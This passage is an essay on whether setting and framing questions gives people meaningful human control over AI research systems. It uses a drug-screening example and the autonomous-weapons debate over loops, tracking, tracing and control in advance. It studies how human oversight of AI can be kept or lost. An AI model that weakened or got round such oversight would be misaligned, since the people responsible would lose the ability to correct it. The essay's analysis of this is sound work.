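# Is choosing and framing questions enough for meaningful human control over AI?

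## What it means to control AI by setting its questions

Question-setting is a division of labour in which people choose and frame a problem and an AI system does the rest of the work. It has become a common picture of research now that AI systems write code, plan experiments and prove theorems, and it usually comes with the reassurance that people stay in charge as long as they choose the questions. Michael Levitt, a Stanford structural biologist and a winner of the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, said at a conference in October 2026 that AI has the answers and people need to ask the questions. 吴 (2026) reported the speech in *人工智能拥有答案，而人类需要提出好问题*, for the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily.

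Levitt first used AI to write Python code he did not understand and to correct his texts. Six AI agents now do that sort of work on his instructions. He compared research to ants looking for food, where perhaps one path in a hundred leads anywhere. Many ideas used to stall because testing them took decades or cost too much, and AI has made each attempt quicker and cheaper. Choosing the question therefore matters more, and the best scientist will be whoever asks the best questions. Levitt also said that scientists remain at the centre of the work, but that alone is not enough to reassure us, since a person can be at the centre of a process without controlling it.

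### From the question to the shortlist

Suppose a health agency has 1,000 candidate compounds for treating a disease and can afford to trial only some of them. It asks an AI research system which of the 1,000 are safe and effective enough for trials in people. The system runs for a few days and returns a shortlist. There are six stages between the agency's first thought and its decision to act.

| Stage | What it involves for the 1,000 compounds | Who does it under question-setting |
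| --- | --- | --- |
| Problem selection | Deciding to look for a treatment for this disease among these compounds | People |
| Framing | Fixing what "safe" and "effective enough" mean, for which patients, and what counts as an answer | People, as far as their wording reaches |
| Choice of method | Picking the data, the toxicity models and a way to combine their scores | AI |
| Execution | Running the predictions on every compound | AI |
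| Interpretation | Deciding what a borderline score means, or a conflict between two models | AI |
| Acceptance | Treating the shortlist as good enough to act on | People may sign, but AI supplies the grounds |

People have more secure control over which problems AI works on than over how those problems are framed, although AI systems have begun to propose their own hypotheses. Daniela Rhodes, a structural biologist at Cambridge, complained in People's Daily Online's *When AI predicts what works, but not why* (2026) that clinical trials have often concentrated on men, so researchers know too little about how drugs affect people of different sexes and ages. If the agency writes "safe" without specifying for whom, whose safety counts will largely depend on the existing trial records rather than on a decision by anyone at the agency.

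Levitt's own view differs from the slogan at the acceptance stage. 吴 wrote that the ability to check matters as much as the ability to ask, and experts at the conference objected to the flood of unverified, low-quality mathematics papers that some models had produced. Levitt told People's Daily Online that the priority is to test predictions against reliable data and make sure others can reproduce the findings. So he wants people to do more than ask questions, but the reassurance still comes from the version of the slogan in which asking is enough.

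A real system could do part of the agency's job. 季 (2026), in *诺奖得主迈克尔·莱维特：AI将应用于药物研发的每一个环节*, reported Levitt's assessment that science has fairly good models of atoms, electrons and proteins but no good models of patients. Ren Feng, a head of the drug company Insilico, said at the same event that his firm had enrolled the first patient in a Phase III trial, the last and largest stage of testing before approval. The trial is for a lung-disease drug whose target and molecule both came from AI. He added that AI does not yet seem able to predict whether such a trial will succeed. The agency's system would be strong on molecules but weak on what happens in people, which is what the agency asked about.

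The trials that follow will catch only some of the system's mistakes. Testing will probably reveal that a compound on the shortlist is dangerous, but a good compound that the system wrongly left off will never reach a patient, and nobody will find out. The agency therefore needs some control over the shortlist itself.

But it would be unfair to demand that officials be able to explain every entry. People's Daily Online notes that regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration require evidence that a medicine is safe and works, not a full account of how it works. Levitt pointed out that biologists work with black boxes all the time. Medicine has long tolerated this kind of gap in understanding, so an official need not know why a compound made the list, provided someone has evidence that it is safe and works.

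### Where meaningful human control came from

The most developed arguments about whether a person who sets a task still controls the result come from the debate over weapons. A commander who gives a weapon a description of its targets and then leaves it alone has made much the same arrangement as the agency. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report produced with a clinic at Harvard Law School, called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and sorted robotic weapons by a person's place in "the loop", meaning the cycle of decisions that ends in an attack:

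- With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and uses force only on a person's command.
- With a human on the loop, the weapon does both by itself while an operator watches and can override it.
- With a human out of the loop, or off it, the weapon does both with no human input.

For the compounds, an official in the loop would approve each one before it joined the shortlist. An official on the loop would watch the screening and could stop it. An official off the loop would see nothing until the list arrived, and an official who only sets the question is off the loop for every stage after framing. Human Rights Watch counted even a weapon with an operator on the loop as fully autonomous if the operator supervised too little to matter.

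The British government answered such worries by promising that weapons would always stay under human control. Article 36, a British organisation that works on legal limits to weapons, did not think the promise meant much. Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) quoted the Ministry of Defence's own doctrine, which described a drone that looks for targets and reports them to a supervisor. The doctrine called it "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire based on its sensor data. Article 36 observed that nobody imagines a weapon operating without a person setting some parameters of its mission, "yet that alone is clearly not sufficient human control". It asked for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, which requires that the people planning an attack have adequate information about the target and its surroundings, that an operator actively start the attack, and that those responsible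 answer for what follows.

Richard Moyes, who runs Article 36, coined the phrase "meaningful human control", and Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the organisation with moving human control to the centre of the debate. In June 2013, two months after Article 36 had rejected parameter-setting as proof of control, a British minister still offered it as such. He conceded that a few defensive systems can run in automatic mode but said there is "always a person involved in setting the parameters", according to Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013). Setting a weapon's parameters is equivalent to setting the questions for a research system.

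That rejection does not automatically apply to research. Article 36 (2016) based much of its case on the laws of war, which require people to make a legal judgment about each attack on a specific objective at a specific time. A shortlist of compounds contains no equivalent of the individual attack, and researchers have months to reconsider it. The argument therefore applies to research only to the extent that its other reasons do.

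Some ideas from the debate over autonomous weapons carry over well. Article 36 began from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts her, without understanding what is going on, does not meaningfully control the weapon. Roff and Moyes (2021), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing first written for UN delegates in April 2016, argue that a user has to understand the outcome she wants, the technology, and the context in which it will run. The agency's officials know the outcome they want because they wrote it down. But writing it down did not teach them how the system weighs a worrying liver score against a promising effect on the disease, or how it handles compounds unlike any it has processed before.

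Control also depends on how long a system runs. Article 36 argued that, in environments of equal complexity, a weapon is under less control if it covers a wider area or runs for longer, partly because the situation changes and partly because the commander may no longer want what she wanted at the start. Such changes are unlikely to affect an afternoon's screening run much, but they can affect a research programme that works for a year from one instruction.

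Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, looked at how armed forces already use weapons with some autonomy. They too require informed and conscious decisions, but they also require that the weapon be designed and tested for control and its operators trained. On their view, much of human control depends on work done before anyone gives an order.

### What the loop leaves out

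By then the concept of the loop was of little use, and some writers now want to abandon it. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that the Defense Department should stop judging AI by it. His first complaint is that a person's place in relation to the loop depends on which process is being described. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping the right speed.

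DiNapoli's military example closely resembles question-setting. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside a piloted one, and Frank Kendall, as Air Force secretary, described the pilot as "calling plays", like a coach in American football. DiNapoli doubts that this puts the pilot in the loop, since nobody would say that a coach who called a play was in the play. He finds "on the loop" a more tempting label. He cites a former NATO secretary general, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, who counts a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop, and the jurist James Baker, who holds that someone is always in the loop because someone wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine. Informed people can therefore describe the same play-caller as in, on or out of the loop. A scientist who sets a question for an AI system is also a play-caller, and these labels don't establish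 whether she has control.

Being in the loop also sets no minimum standard for what the person does. DiNapoli describes the Army's C-RAM system, which detects incoming rockets and mortar rounds and shoots them down. An operator certifies the target, usually in a very small window of time, and a former operator said this is close to the limit of what people can react to. That operator is as much in the loop as someone with an hour to think. The philosopher Veluwenkamp (2022) explains that being present is not enough, because a person who lacks the information to assess a system's recommendation cannot tell when to step in, and it is then not appropriate to hold her responsible for stepping in or holding back.

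Heather Roff, who developed the concept of meaningful human control with Moyes, objects in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* to reading it as physical control, which nobody has over an arrow once it leaves the bow. She writes that it consists of processes and rules that people create and govern before, during and after the use of a weapon. She also reports that Moyes privately called it a political concept, meant to bring states to the negotiating table. This helps explain why it stayed vague and why, as UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* pointed out, people soon disagreed about whether it applied to individual attacks or to whole weapons. Roff's correction somewhat supports the case for question-setting, because distance from the action is no objection by itself, and a well-put question could in principle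 be one of the rules through which people govern a system.

### Tracking and tracing

The policy papers list the components of control but don't define it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to develop a theory of control, and most later philosophical work on the subject builds on theirs. They began with the philosophy of free will, where philosophers have long asked what kind of control over an action makes a person responsible for it.

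John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out an account of "guidance control" in 1998. A person has guidance control over an action when the mechanism that leads to it meets two conditions. First, the mechanism must respond to reasons. This means that a person acting on it would, in a wide enough range of circumstances, recognise a strong reason to act otherwise and behave differently. A man whose severe agoraphobia stops him from going outside to help an injured neighbour fails this condition, because he recognises the reason to go but cannot act on it. Second, the mechanism must be the person's own, in the sense that she knows it has effects in the world and accepts that others may praise or blame her for them. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result, because she chose to use the coin.

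This theory is compatibilist, meaning it holds that people can be responsible even if their actions have ordinary causes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven chose it for that reason. If responsibility does not require freedom from causation, handing part of a decision to a machine does not by itself remove responsibility. They treat the AI system as part of the mechanism by which people act and ask whether the combined mechanism of people and machine still meets both conditions.

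To make responsiveness precise they borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For Nozick, a person knows a proposition P when P is true, she believes it, and two further conditionals hold:

- If P were false, she would not believe P.
- If P were true, she would believe P.

These are subjunctive conditionals, which concern what would happen if things were different, so a perfect record in the actual world does not show that they are true. Suppose a viewer leaves a live tennis final to make coffee. Rain stops the match, the broadcaster fills in with last year's final between the same two players, and she comes back to see one of them about to win. She switches off, sure that he is this year's champion. Play resumes and he does win. Her belief is true and she had good grounds for it, but she did not know he had won, because she would have believed it even if he had lost.

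A machine can have the same fault. Developers train a picture classifier to tell wolves from huskies, and it sorts new pictures without a mistake. But it relies on snow in the background, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures and not in the husky pictures, so it will label a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The agency could have this problem without knowing it. Suppose its system learned mainly from trials in men under fifty. It might score very well on past drugs while tracking safety in men under fifty, and the difference would appear only with a compound that harms older women. Using the word "safe" in the question would not reveal this. Someone has to test the system on drugs that are safe for men under fifty but not for other people.

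Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition requires a system to track both facts and the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons were different. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this with a thermometer, whose mercury responds to temperature but not to humidity. The system need not be infallible, so probabilistic systems can qualify, but people have to set a reasonable threshold for how responsive a system must be for a given purpose.

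Veluwenkamp points out that "reasons" is ambiguous. Someone who takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain has a motivating reason. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of the act, so if the sky is going to stay clear, she has no normative reason to take the umbrella, whatever she believes. He argues that a system under meaningful human control has to track normative reasons. But a question reflects what the people who wrote it believed and wanted at the time. If the agency forgot that many patients with the disease also take blood thinners, a system that kept strictly to the request would follow the agency's motivating reasons and miss a normative one. A system that corrected the omission would track normative reasons better, but it would also be doing some of the framing.

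Tracing is the counterpart of ownership. In philosophers' standard example, a drunk driver cannot control the car when it crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his choice to drink when he knew he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to systems that many people have helped design or use. They require that at least one of these people be in a position to understand both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately blame her for those effects.

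The requirement that one person meet both parts is easy to overlook, but it matters because one person may understand a system while another accepts responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits well but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon. They all act in good faith, but none of them satisfies the condition. The same could happen at the agency. The developers might know that their toxicity model is poor for the elderly but assume that the agency will check, while the official knows that her name is on the shortlist but assumes that the model is good.

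On this account, the people whose reasons a system tracks may be far removed from its users, such as its designers or the legislators who regulate it. The account requires only that they be human. A screening system could therefore be under meaningful human control because it faithfully follows the priorities of the company that built it, while the agency using it to ask questions controls very little. The reassurance that people keep control by setting the questions thus depends on whether the people asking are in control, not just on whether someone is.

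The other consequence is that control does not guarantee good results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The weapon does what she wants for her reasons, so it is under meaningful human control, and she is guilty of an unlawful attack. An agency that wanted a long shortlist to impress a minister, and got one, would also be in control. The quality of a shortlist therefore does not show whether people had control.

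### Power over outcomes and fair blame

People want control over AI so that they can change what happens and have a fair basis for holding someone responsible. The two usually occur together, but setting an AI's questions can provide either one without the other.

Suppose the official adds "in patients over 65" to her request, and forty compounds drop off the list. Her choice of words gives her real power over the outcome. But suppose one of the remaining compounds damages the heart, for a reason contained in a model that nobody at the agency understands or could have understood. She had no way to foresee this harm, so blaming her for it would be unfair.

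In the opposite case, the official is better informed. She is a toxicologist who knows the system thoroughly, including its weakness on heart effects, and starts it anyway under an arrangement that sends the results straight to the trial sites. She can change nothing after that, but she is still responsible, for the same reason the drunk driver is.

Institutions can also blame people who had little power, even when doing so isn't very fair. In August 2017 the US destroyer John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. As DiNapoli recounts, the Navy concluded that crew mistakes caused the accident and charged the captain and a chief petty officer. The National Transportation Safety Board then found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made such mistakes more likely. Nobody who developed or deployed that system faced any known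 consequences. Madeleine Elish calls this pattern the "moral crumple zone", because the person nearest the controls absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. An official who signs off on an AI system's shortlist could easily be blamed in the same way.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose that a person's responsibility should match her ability and authority to control the system. By that rule, the official is responsible for the question, including any omission, such as forgetting to mention older patients. Whether she is also responsible for a particular compound on the list depends on whether she could have understood why it was there and could have refused it. Her authority to word the request does not guarantee that she could do either.

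## The view that limits set in advance are enough

Some writers on autonomous weapons would say the official has more control than that. They defend control in advance, in which people set a system's goals and limits before it runs and don't supervise it while it runs. If this works for weapons, carefully framing a question might also give people enough control in research.

Wood (2026), a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology whose paper appeared online in November 2025, considers the case that looks worst for this view, a weapon that nobody can supervise or recall after launch. He argues that such a weapon can still be under meaningful human control. Article 36 and Human Rights Watch demand control over individual attacks. Wood calls this demand a ban in disguise, since it would outlaw missile defences that armed forces have long used, many of which fire with nobody in or on the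 loop. Taken literally, the demand might also outlaw a bomb that scatters warheads over an area, because no one can foresee exactly what each warhead will encounter.

At least two governments hold positions closer to Wood's than to the campaigners'. Horowitz (2025) notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the United States has no rule requiring a human in the loop, though officials and experts often cite one. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye told other states that references to human control should not be read as requiring constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

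### Narrowing what a weapon can do

In Wood's account, control comes from limiting what a weapon could do, and some of these limits are crude. A weapon that carries one grenade cannot bring down a multi-storey building. One that can travel only five miles cannot reach a city fifty miles away, and one that switches itself off after an hour will do nothing after that unless it malfunctions. Commanders can add operational constraints, which are limits on where and when they use the weapon.

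His main example is an anti-tank weapon that relies on radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. The commander can work around this by keeping the weapon away from farmland and building sites, or by sending it out at night, when farmers are unlikely to be on their machines but enemy tanks are still in the field.

Targeting parameters then set what the weapon must detect before it fires. The commander might require all three sensors to agree, but turn off the vibration sensor on soft ground, where it can barely detect even a tank. She can also raise the confidence threshold, or load a list of markings that identify objects the weapon must never strike. She still doesn't approve each strike, but these settings make the weapon's behaviour much more predictable.

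Suppose she sends the weapon to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square, and it hits a bulldozer. Wood says she was still in control because she knew this could happen, took precautions and accepted the remaining risk, like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing. He argues that people control the processes they set in motion but never fully control the outcomes. He calls a system "will-extending" when its user not only launches it but also knows it well enough to foresee and limit what it will do, so that it carries out a decision she has already made.

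Wood contrasts this with "will-offloading" systems. His main example is software that recommends targets to military staff. A person approves every strike, yet Wood thinks such software can undermine human agency more than an unsupervised weapon does. The recommendation comes first and influences what the person thinks next, and people often trust the machine's judgment over their own. Wood believes that someone who simply defers is no longer making moral choices, although he accepts that good design and training can help.

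This is awkward for question-setting, because the health agency also receives recommendations and approves them. Wood considers a similar objection, that the people who commission target-recommending software set its parameters first, so it is not obvious how they differ from someone who launches a weapon. He answers that whoever launches the weapon has to think through the whole engagement beforehand, since there will be no second chance, whereas the user of an advice system acts after receiving the advice. By that test, the agency extends its will only if it settles in advance what evidence qualifies a compound for the list and what will happen to the compounds that qualify. If it asks a loose question and waits for the results, it has offloaded the judgment, even if an official later signs the shortlist.

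### Who writes the rules

Wood borrows a distinction between two loops from Sean Welsh's article in The Conversation, *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars*. In the policy loop, someone sets the rules for whom, where and how a weapon fights, and in the firing loop, a person or machine applies them. The Patriot anti-missile system has people in both loops, because programmers key in the rules it uses to select targets and a person must press a button before it fires. A naval mine has people only in the policy loop.

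Wood holds that the policy loop is what matters for control, but Welsh asked for people in both loops wherever the pace of battle permits. He treated mines and fast ship defences as exceptions, and called for a ban on taking people out of the policy loop.

The wording of the agency's request belongs to the policy loop, but so do some of the system's later choices. When the system picks a toxicity model and decides how to weigh liver damage against heart damage, it sets rules by which compounds pass or fail. So people who only set the question control part of the policy loop, and anyone who relies on Welsh's distinction should want them to control all of it.

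*NATO's Targeting Process* (Roorda, 2015) shows that exercising control in advance can take a great deal of work. NATO's political council approves broad sets of targets, and a commander turns the council's aims into military goals. Staff then analyse the goals, develop and check individual targets, compare and assign weapons, plan and carry out the mission, and assess the results, which feed into the next round. Apart from the assessment, this work leads up to what Roorda calls the "point of no return", after which nobody can influence the direct effects. For a sniper, that point is the pull of the trigger, but for a machine that hunts tanks by itself, it comes earlier, at launch.

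Whoever launches the weapon must therefore be satisfied beforehand that the attack should go ahead. Roorda says she needs to know the situation, how the weapon is likely to behave, what could change before it strikes, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the mission and the law require. If she is not convinced, she should postpone or cancel the attack. He also points out that the laws of war require the weapon's use to have lawful effects, not that the weapon itself be able to tell a soldier from a civilian. People can often secure those effects through planning. An agency that planned to Roorda's standard would do far more than ask which compounds are safe.

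Merel Ekelhof, who talked to more than fifty military practitioners, found that pilots already depend on work of this kind. In *Autonomous weapons*, a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), she gives the example of an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. The pilot has a package that gives the target's coordinates, the aim point, the recommended weapons and an estimate of the likely harm to civilians. The pilot does not gather intelligence or analyse the law, and will probably never see the compound. The bomb's computer suggests when to release it, the pilot presses the switch, and the bomb steers itself by satellite.

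It's debatable whether this pilot exercises meaningful human control, and Ekelhof thinks that may be the wrong question. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and commanders have already vetted the target. Control is spread among them, so the question should be whether the military organisation as a whole has it.

This supports control in advance, because it shows that the last person to act need not understand everything. But the pilot's trust depends on other people having done the earlier work. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) estimates that intelligence staff do roughly 85 to 90 percent of targeting, and she finds that militaries are introducing AI into that work first. She thinks AI could give people a better grasp of the battlefield or take away an unacceptable amount of their control. If one AI system replaced the analysts and legal advisers, the pilot would press the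 same switch with much less human judgment behind it. Much the same happens in research when a person sets the question and AI does the work that other researchers would have done.

### The thermostat

Wood also argues against the tracking condition, which requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts. In his example, he sets his office thermostat to 72°F. A colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting and may fall ill if the room is too cold, which gives Wood a moral reason to turn up the heat. The thermostat cannot respond to that reason, yet it is plainly under his control.

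Wood imagines a smarter thermostat to answer the objection that an ordinary one is too simple to count as autonomous. It senses how warm he feels and uses machine learning to improve. On the day of the meeting he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room and his colleague suffers. Wood insists that he had control even if he could change the settings only early that morning, and that the failure is his own because he forgot about his colleague.

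Wood is right that a user's lapse does not show a loss of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would agree, since they say that even a commander who knowingly breaks the law is in control of her weapon. But the thermostat example refutes the tracking condition only if the device must do the tracking alone, and their theory is about a person and a device acting together. If Wood had remembered his colleague, he would have chosen a different setting, and the room would have been warmer. Together, he and the thermostat are fairly responsive to reasons, so the example may satisfy the condition he uses it to refute. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do give some basis for his objection, though, when they complain that autonomous weapons cannot track the reasoning that international law requires. This seems to require the weapon itself to track that reasoning, and Wood correctly replies that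 the law does not require this of weapons.

The thermostat also differs from research in a way that matters more for question-setting, because its owner already knows what result he wants and only has to choose a setting. Principles into Practice's *What does "Meaningful Human Control" mean?* quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's definition of control, in which A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of its normal states A wants. Wood can drive the ordinary thermostat to any temperature in its range. But an official asks a research system which compounds are safe because she does not know, and being able to drive it to any conclusion she wanted would ruin the inquiry. Control over research therefore has to mean control over how the system reaches its conclusions and what people then do with them.

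### Answering for what others do

People can be responsible for an outcome that someone else brings about. A famous example comes from Bernard Williams, an opponent of systematic moral theories, especially utilitarianism (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bernard Williams*). Jim, a traveller, arrives in a South American town where a captain is about to have twenty captives shot. Because Jim is an honoured guest, the captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots the other one himself. If Jim refuses, all twenty will die.

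Williams used the case to ask whether Jim should treat deaths that the captain causes as if Jim had caused them, but it is just as useful for thinking about the captain. Even if Jim shoots one captive, the captain is still to blame for that death. He is to blame whatever Jim chooses, because he arranged matters so that every option included a killing.

An official who sets a question is a little like the captain, because she decides what the system will choose among. She may even carry more of the responsibility than he does, since a machine cannot share it as Jim could. But the captain set only two options and knew how each would end, while the official has a list of 1,000 compounds and does not know how any of them would turn out in patients. If she asked an AI system why the disease gets worse over time, she would not even have a list of options. She would have to answer for asking the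 question and for the precautions she took, but she could not be responsible for each result in the way the captain is, because she could not foresee it.

A more ordinary precedent is the head of a laboratory, who may choose the problems without running an experiment for years. Another is a minister, who sets a policy that thousands of officials carry out. Most people would say both direct the work and would hold them answerable for it. If delegating work meant losing control of it, nobody in charge of anything large would have any control.

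I think this is the best everyday argument for question-setting, but laboratory heads and ministers do not work purely in advance.

Civil servants warn the minister when a policy is going wrong. Students in a laboratory bring odd results to the weekly meeting and ask whether to pursue them. The head of the laboratory has usually done similar experiments herself, so she and her students mean roughly the same thing by "contaminated" or "good enough". If she handed over a question in January and heard nothing until the paper arrived in December, she would be more like a funder than a director. An AI system could also stop and ask for guidance, but people would then be supervising it as it worked, which control in advance was supposed to make unnecessary.

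### What would limit a research system

Wood's argument has to assume that users act in good faith, know the system's limitations and use it within narrow bounds of time and place, and that the system does not learn during use. He expects his reasoning to extend, with changes, to doctors, insurers, teachers and artists, partly because controls that are acceptable in war should be acceptable in less dangerous fields. But although a tank-hunting weapon is dangerous, its job is much easier to specify in advance than most research.

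Wood uses "good faith" to mean that developers, companies and states at least try to obey the law, since no rule helps with people who ignore all rules. The agency can probably meet this assumption, but it could still make an honest error. If it asks for the compounds with the lowest predicted toxicity, the search will tend to favour compounds whose toxicity the model underestimates, so the shortlist can look safer than it is even when everyone acts in good faith.

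A system's limitations are harder to know. The commander knows that her weapon confuses tanks with bulldozers, and the agency can learn similar things by testing its system on drugs with known effects. But a new compound can be unlike anything in the tests, whereas only a limited range of heavy vehicles is likely to turn up in a field. Even for weapons, Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* warns that commanders rarely know fully how a system will perform, although it argues that their advance limits can matter more than an operator's last-minute intervention. Roorda noticed that, paradoxically, a commander may place more restrictions on a more sophisticated weapon because she cannot tell how it will respond. Researchers have the opposite incentive, because a more capable system lets them ask broader questions.

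States have drafted fairly concrete limits on time and place. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, classifies a weapon as autonomous even when an operator has set its target parameters, and calls for states to limit what such a weapon can do. Most of these limits have a rough equivalent for the compound search.

| Limit on a weapon | Nearest limit on the compound search | What the limit leaves open |
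| --- | --- | --- |
| Types of target | A fixed list of compounds and a fixed form of answer | Which compounds count as safe |
| Geographical scope | The databases, networks and equipment the system can reach | Where people will use the results |
| Duration | Running time and computing budget | How good the reasoning is within that time |
| Number of engagements | The number of compounds it may shortlist or tests it may order | Whether it picks the right ones |
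| No significant change to the mission without a person | Permitted methods and locked thresholds | Choices the agency never thought to specify |
| Deactivation | A stopping rule | Results that people have already acted on |

These substitutes work well for limiting what a system can do. A system without access to laboratory equipment cannot make a dangerous compound, just as a weapon with a five-mile range cannot hit a distant city. They work much less well for limiting what a system concludes. A commander can choose a stretch of desert where even a badly mistaken weapon will find no civilians to hit. Research has no such empty area, because a false conclusion can do harm wherever people rely on it. A smaller budget may only mean that the system spends less to reach the false conclusion.

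What the words in a question refer to can also change over time. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC wants to restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank remains a military object, but a civilian bus that carried troops in the morning may no longer be one by the time the weapon strikes. Some research terms, such as a compound's melting point, are similarly stable. But what counts as "safe enough for trials" depends on what other treatments exist and which other drugs patients take, and both can change during a long project.

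In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) considers whether people could authorise a system's future actions through a kind of contract made beforehand, including in very slow operations. A year-long research programme would be such an operation, and the people writing the contract would have to anticipate a year of discoveries.

That makes the ban on learning the hardest assumption to keep. Wood excludes weapons that learn in the field, and under the UN draft a weapon must not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. The agency can follow this rule by applying the same locked model to all 1,000 compounds. An open-ended inquiry would break it, because each finding should affect what the system investigates next. Locking the model wouldn't prevent this, since the system can still revise its plan in its working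 notes. The agency could let the system learn freely but require a person to approve any major change of direction. That would be sensible, but it would bring people back into the work while it is going on.

Wood's argument therefore applies fairly well to the compound search, if the agency does more than ask its question. It would have to specify the patients, methods and thresholds, test the system for known weaknesses, and have it set aside any compound too unfamiliar to judge. An official who had done all this would have real control over the shortlist, and watching the system run would add little.

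The argument is much weaker if the agency tells the system to spend a year finding out why the disease gets worse and to follow whatever looks promising. Officials could still cap its spending, keep it out of patient records and stop it from ordering experiments. But they would not decide which explanations it pursued or dropped during the year.

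## The view that setting questions leaves only the appearance of control

Critics of question-setting would say that the officials behind the year-long project were never really in charge, even though they asked the question and will receive the answer. Some would say the same about the compound search, however well the agency prepared, because many of the choices that decide which compounds make the list come between the question and the signature.

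### Control over each attack

Article 36 and Human Rights Watch want people to control each attack, not just the operation it belongs to. Suppose a commander sends a weapon into a valley for a week with orders to destroy enemy armour, and it strikes forty times. On Monday she judged that the operation was lawful and worth the likely harm. But the laws of war also require that each target be military and that hitting it not do excessive harm to civilians. She could not have known on Monday that a family would be sheltering beside one of the tanks on Thursday. If "an attack" came to mean the whole week, her judgement on Monday would have to cover all forty strikes.

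The philosopher Peter Asaro gave a moral and legal version of this argument in 2012. He held that nobody may give a machine the authority to start using lethal force unless a person has determined that the force is legitimate in each case. He thought the laws of war already require this, because applying terms such as "proportionate" requires someone to weigh the particular situation. On his view, a rule written beforehand cannot do that, even if it usually gives the right result.

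The British Ministry of Defence once described an autonomous system as one whose overall activity is predictable even when its individual actions are not. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who quote this definition, think it makes simpler machines sound too predictable, since surroundings such as a city at war also affect what a machine does. But the definition does describe what worries the campaigners. The agency might know from past tests that nine in ten compounds on such a shortlist turn out to be safe, which gives it some control over the quality of the list as a whole. But a volunteer in a trial takes only one compound, and the agency may not know whether that one is safe.

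The usual reply is that requiring control over every attack would ban defences that hardly anyone objects to, which is why Wood calls the requirement a ban in disguise. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept much of this. Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS select and engage targets on their own, so they count as autonomous under the American definition, yet no state has challenged their autonomy in international meetings. Israel's Harpy NG also fits the definition but is much more troubling. It can circle over an area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars to destroy, and it is poor at noticing civilians who come into view.

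Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, objects that requiring a person to approve each strike removes the speed that makes the weapon useful. She would look for human control in the weapon's design and in the decision to send it to a particular place, such as open sea or desert.

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a graded model, in which the amount of human control depends on the weapon and its use. The model requires people to keep three roles in every case: they must be able to stop a malfunction from becoming an unlawful attack, be in a position to answer for the result, and make the moral decision about the people affected. Since nobody can be sure how these weapons will behave, the default is strict human control over selecting and attacking targets. States can relax this default for a particular weapon and use only if they agree internationally that less control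 would still preserve the three roles.

This answers the objection about defensive systems fairly well, but it also drops the claim that a person must approve every strike. The remaining rule limits who may grant exceptions, and the user cannot grant one to herself.

The agency could borrow that rule. The legal argument doesn't apply to a shortlist, but the three roles do. Someone would have to be able to stop a dangerous compound from reaching the first volunteer, someone would have to be accountable for letting it through, and a person would have to decide that volunteers should bear the risk. By default, a toxicologist would review every entry, and a regulator, not the agency, would decide which cases needed less review. The toxicologist would also need to check a sample of the rejected compounds.

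### What governments agreed in Geneva

Governments have debated a similar question under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. The convention's expert group spent three years drafting elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons. It works by consensus, so one objection can block a text. The group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) included a requirement for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair then moved this phrase from the part on existing law to the part on duties specific to these weapons.

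*'인간 통제' 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21, describes how Pakistan distinguished judgement from control. Judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and whether the attacker has taken all feasible precautions. Control means being able to act on those decisions, by starting, stopping or changing an attack, or by setting the weapon's area, running time and type of target. By that definition, someone who frames a question well has exercised control but may still have left much of the judgement to the machine.

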